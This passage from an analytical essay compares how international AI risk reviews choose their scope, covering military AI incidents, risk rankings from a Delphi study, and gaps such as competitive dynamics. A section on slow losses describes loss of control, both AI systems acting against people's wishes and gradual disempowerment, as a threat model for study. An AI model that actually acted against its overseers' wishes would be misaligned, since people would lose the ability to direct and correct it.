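- failures and limitations of AI systems

These domains have 24 subdomains, one of which, on risks from several AI agents interacting, was a later addition.

The first version drew on 43 frameworks, and the average framework covered about a third of the subdomains. The least covered subdomain was AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could suffer harm or deserve rights, which 2% of the frameworks mentioned. About 12% mentioned competitive dynamics, in which companies or countries neglect safety as they race each other. About the same share mentioned the risk that AI-generated content pollutes the information people rely on until they no longer agree on basic facts.

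The international reviews are broader than most frameworks. The UN panel, for example, devotes a whole section to the loss of a shared reality. But none of the reviews has a section on AI welfare, and neither safety report has a risk section on competitive dynamics.

The repository has weaknesses as a yardstick. A risk that many authors copy from each other will appear often, whether or not it is large. Broad categories can also hide omissions. One subdomain combines cyberattacks with the development and use of weapons, including autonomous ones. A review that covered only hacking would count as covering that subdomain, and the tally would not show that it left out autonomous weapons.

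### The same questions every five years

The other point of comparison is the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which Stanford University administers. It grew out of a panel on the long-term future of AI that met in 2008 and 2009. According to AI100, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz found the panel's questions too large for a single study and proposed a programme lasting a century. Stanford accepted the proposal in 2014.

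The AI100 study published its first report in 2016. A standing committee sets the questions and recruits a new group of researchers every five years to answer them. AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released* (2021) describes the second report as answering 12 standing questions and two others for the public, industry, governments and AI researchers. Its standing questions included which advances were most important, where AI offered the most promising opportunities, which of its dangers were most pressing, and how public opinion had changed.

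The third report came out on 10 November 2026 under the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. It again answers 12 standing questions. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), it also revisits the predictions of 2021 and examines why specialists underestimated how far larger models would go. Looking back in this way is useful because readers learn from the new edition itself that the 2021 panel did not foresee ChatGPT. The standing questions also make it hard to drop a subject quietly, as the safety report did with market concentration.

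But five years is a long time in AI, and the panel expects its report to be out of date by the time people read it. The questions are also broad enough that a panel could answer the one about dangers without mentioning, say, copyright.

Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists the study's 12 main conclusions. Many match those of the international reviews, including those on cybersecurity, fake recordings and the dominance of American and Chinese developers. At least four subjects are more prominent than in the safety reports: military AI, the public's lack of influence over AI, AI's effects on science, and the financial risks of the investment boom.

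Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports an opinion survey in which 56% of experts but only 17% of the American public expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. This matters for any review by experts, because they may judge which risks are tolerable very differently from the people who would bear them.

AI100's panel also disagrees with Bengio's team about what will limit progress. The panel concludes that developers are already running short of good training data and that larger models are becoming prohibitively expensive. Bengio's team expected there to be enough chips and energy until about 2030, but was less sure about money. Both groups think developers now depend more on reasoning systems, so they may disagree more about what will drive future progress than about how fast it will be.

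Agreement between reviews is weaker evidence on jobs than on other topics, because the reviews draw on the same studies, and reviewing a study twice doesn't make it more reliable. The AI100 panel cites the 19% gap in young Americans' employment and the Danish research that found no effect on pay or hours, both of which also appear elsewhere in the debate.

### Military AI

On 6 July 2026, five days after the UN panel published its report, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) explains that AI was guiding a group of drones that their operators could no longer control. The drones had learned to look for fuel canisters, and the operators had identified some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous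 weapons against civilians. He thinks treating every fuel canister as a target was probably a war crime, even though the people weren't the target.

Such an attack falls outside all four documents, for different reasons. The General Assembly limited the UN panel to the non-military domain. The code of practice helps developers follow the EU's AI Act, which excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. The Act still covers a chatbot on general sale, even if an army also buys it.

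The safety reports have no such legal limit. In their statement of scope, Bengio and colleagues restrict the 2026 edition to general-purpose AI and don't mention military uses. Their note on what they dropped since 2025 understandably doesn't mention military uses either, since the earlier edition had no section on them. The restriction to general-purpose AI reasonably justifies leaving out a drone's targeting software, which does one task.

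That does not justify leaving out chatbots that soldiers use. Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much* describes a CNN investigation into an incident in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. An American special operations analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when an official found the mistake.

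There are practical arguments for leaving military AI to others. Governments already negotiate over autonomous weapons in a separate UN forum, and some might have opposed a scientific panel that could examine their armed forces. Much of the evidence is secret, and countries at war have reasons to exaggerate. According to Thorne, for example, Ukraine's defence ministry claimed in August 2026 that over 70 AI systems were helping its forces hit targets, which outsiders can't easily check.

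Other reviews have covered military AI despite these difficulties. The Global Challenges Foundation's report on catastrophic risks includes the chapter *AI in military decision-making* (Garcia, 2025), which identifies the use of AI in nuclear command and communications systems as the most serious long-term danger. Infobae reports that the AI100 panel found that lethal attack decisions had already been made without human involvement, and that the panel wants new rules of combat.

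In August the United Nations and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target people autonomously. The attack in Zaporizhzhia is consistent with that wording because the drones were looking for canisters, but it killed people who were running for shelter. A review that counted only weapons aimed at people would miss those deaths.

### Should a review rank the risks?

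Bengio and colleagues write that a clear understanding of the risks will allow institutions to act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". But they don't rank their eight risks or estimate how likely the harms are. Their report's numerical forecasts are about the progress and use of AI, such as its share of electricity consumption. The United Nations panel says it focuses on some of the most pressing risks, which implies a ranking, but it doesn't publish one. The EU code contains a simple ranking, since it requires every signatory to assess four risks and leaves the rest to the developer's judgement.

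Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland have tried to rank the risks explicitly. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes three rounds in late 2025, in which 272 experts rated the repository's 24 subdomains by the probability and severity of harm. They also judged who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was most responsible for reducing it. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics were among the five risks the experts expected to cause the most severe harm within five years.

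Published frameworks rarely mention competitive dynamics, which is a good argument for asking experts to rank risks, because a ranking can show that a subject has received too little attention. Officials also have to divide their money among risks, and if reviewers give them no estimates, they may rely on the order of the chapters or the number of pages devoted to each risk. People can also revise a published probability when new evidence arrives, as forecasters did after the laboratory trial with novices.

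The Delphi study's results also show how hard such numbers are to interpret. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, reports that for 18 of the 24 risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% if current practices continue. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused over a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of civilisation.

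The two thresholds, a million deaths and $100 billion in losses, are far from equivalent. Equating them values each death at $100,000, whereas American regulators usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that value, $100 billion corresponds to fewer than 10,000 deaths. Economic losses can also reach the financial threshold fairly easily. According to FBI figures in the AI100 report, Americans lost almost $21 billion to internet scams and crime in 2025, so five similar years would exceed $100 billion, though AI would be responsible for only part of it. A government that saw only the 10% figure could not tell whether the experts expected mass deaths or large losses from fraud.

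It is also unclear what the 18 probabilities mean together. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

If the same event would trigger all 18, the chance would be only 10%. The experts' answers are consistent with either case, and a government would prepare very differently for each.

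PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a member of the expert panel who called the question itself "severely flawed" because AI has already done substantial harm and will continue to do so even if its benefits are larger. The panel member gave the example of 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year who lose a year's work to AI. Their losses total $10 million, but that figure leaves out what their former clients save. A probability of harm therefore can't show whether society as a whole is worse off.

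For these reasons, a single ranking of the risks would be hard to defend, but they are weaker arguments against publishing any estimates. A review could give separate figures for deaths and financial losses, along with the range of expert opinion, and leave the weighing to governments.

### Slow losses and chains of small failures

The 2026 report describes loss of control mainly as the result of AI systems acting against people's wishes. But people could also lose influence while every system did as instructed, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies take people's interests into account partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and buy things. If AI did most of the work, they would have less reason to consider those interests. Competition would make the process hard to stop, since a company that kept people in charge might lose business to one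 that didn't.

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who helped develop this argument in 2025, were in the writing group for the 2026 safety report. That report covers parts of the subject in its sections on jobs and human autonomy, but has no section on the whole process. The 2025 edition briefly distinguished active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people hand over decisions and gradually stop overseeing them. The UN panel warns that wealth could shift from workers to the owners of capital and that concentrated AI could "enable authoritarian capture", but treats these as separate findings.

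Two experiments that the AI100 panel cites suggest how some of the links might work. In one, people who heard that AI was replacing jobs took part less in politics. That would connect the labour market to democracy, two subjects that the reviews cover in separate chapters. In the other, participants could delegate a task to an AI system by giving it a general goal such as making more money. The share who behaved honestly fell from 95% to as little as 12%, perhaps because people feel less responsible for dishonesty they didn't explicitly ask for.

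Neither experiment shows a decades-long loss of human influence. Earlier machines also took over a great deal of human work, and ordinary people in many countries gained political rights during the same period. The argument is also hard to test, because almost any trend towards automation could seem to support it. Reviewers could make it easier to test by tracking a few measures, such as workers' share of national income or how often officials overturn an AI system's recommendation.

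Risks can also combine quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) concludes from a series of expert conversations that AI risk doesn't belong to any single domain and arises from interactions between AI tools and the institutions that use them. In the incident with the Chinese ship, for example, the chatbot made a factual error, which is a reliability problem, and the analyst trusted it, which Bengio's team would discuss under human autonomy. Neither failure is unusual, but together, during a war, they nearly led to an armed confrontation.

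Separate chapters can miss an increase in risk, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 AI-written intelligence reports contain a serious error and that human checks catch 90% of those, so ten bad reports get through. If pressure to work faster lowers the share caught to 50%, 50 get through, even though the AI system is just as reliable as before. A chapter on the system's reliability would not show this increase.

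The UN panel mentions that new risks may arise when several AI agents interact, and the attack on Hugging Face later confirmed this. Other kinds of interaction are easy to overlook because different specialists usually write the reviews' sections on jobs, cyberattacks and reliability.

### How five decisions changed the picture

Each of the five scope decisions (systems, harms, period, evidence and benefits) changed readers' impression of at least one case.

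The choice of which systems to cover mattered most for the July attack on Hugging Face, which came from an internal test. Reviewers and regulators had concentrated on models that the public can use, or soon will, so readers of the 2026 safety report would have expected most of the danger to begin with a model's release.

Criminals and hostile states look like a larger part of the problem in the 2026 review than in the 2025 review only because the 2026 review dropped other harms.

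The period mattered for the forecast of time horizons. By May 2026, agents had reached a level on METR's tests that Bengio's team had not expected until 2027 or 2028, so a minister who trusted the forecast would have thought there was more time to prepare.

The impression a review gives of AI's role in biological weapons depends on the evidence it includes. A review limited to attacks that have happened would leave out AI's role. Adding the laboratory trial with novices would make the review sound reassuring, and adding the experts' forecasts of a very deadly or costly outbreak as well would alarm most readers.

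Whether a review covers the benefits of AI can affect what policymakers decide, for example in medicine. The 2026 safety report cites a study of doctors who got worse at detecting tumours on their own, and a health minister who had read only that report might restrict AI in hospitals. A colleague who had read only the UN panel's account of eye screening in India might buy more AI. The two findings concern different tools and patients, so each minister could be right about the case they had read about but still misjudge other medical uses of AI.

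### What a missing subject means

Readers can take an omission at face value when the authors explain it. For example, they can reasonably infer that Bengio and colleagues left the environment and copyright to other reviews. That doesn't mean the other reviews covered these subjects, and the UN panel barely did.

A subject missing from a review may still be important. The UN panel left out military AI because of its mandate, not because its members thought it a minor risk. Neither safety report has a risk section on competitive dynamics, although the Delphi experts expected them to cause some of the most severe harm.

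An unexplained omission is harder to interpret. The authors may have found too little evidence, run out of space or never considered the subject. Readers of the 2026 safety report can't tell which applied to market concentration and the global research divide, so they can only look for another source. For military AI, that currently means AI100 or a private foundation, because the governments that commissioned the international reviews have not asked for an assessment of it in those reviews.
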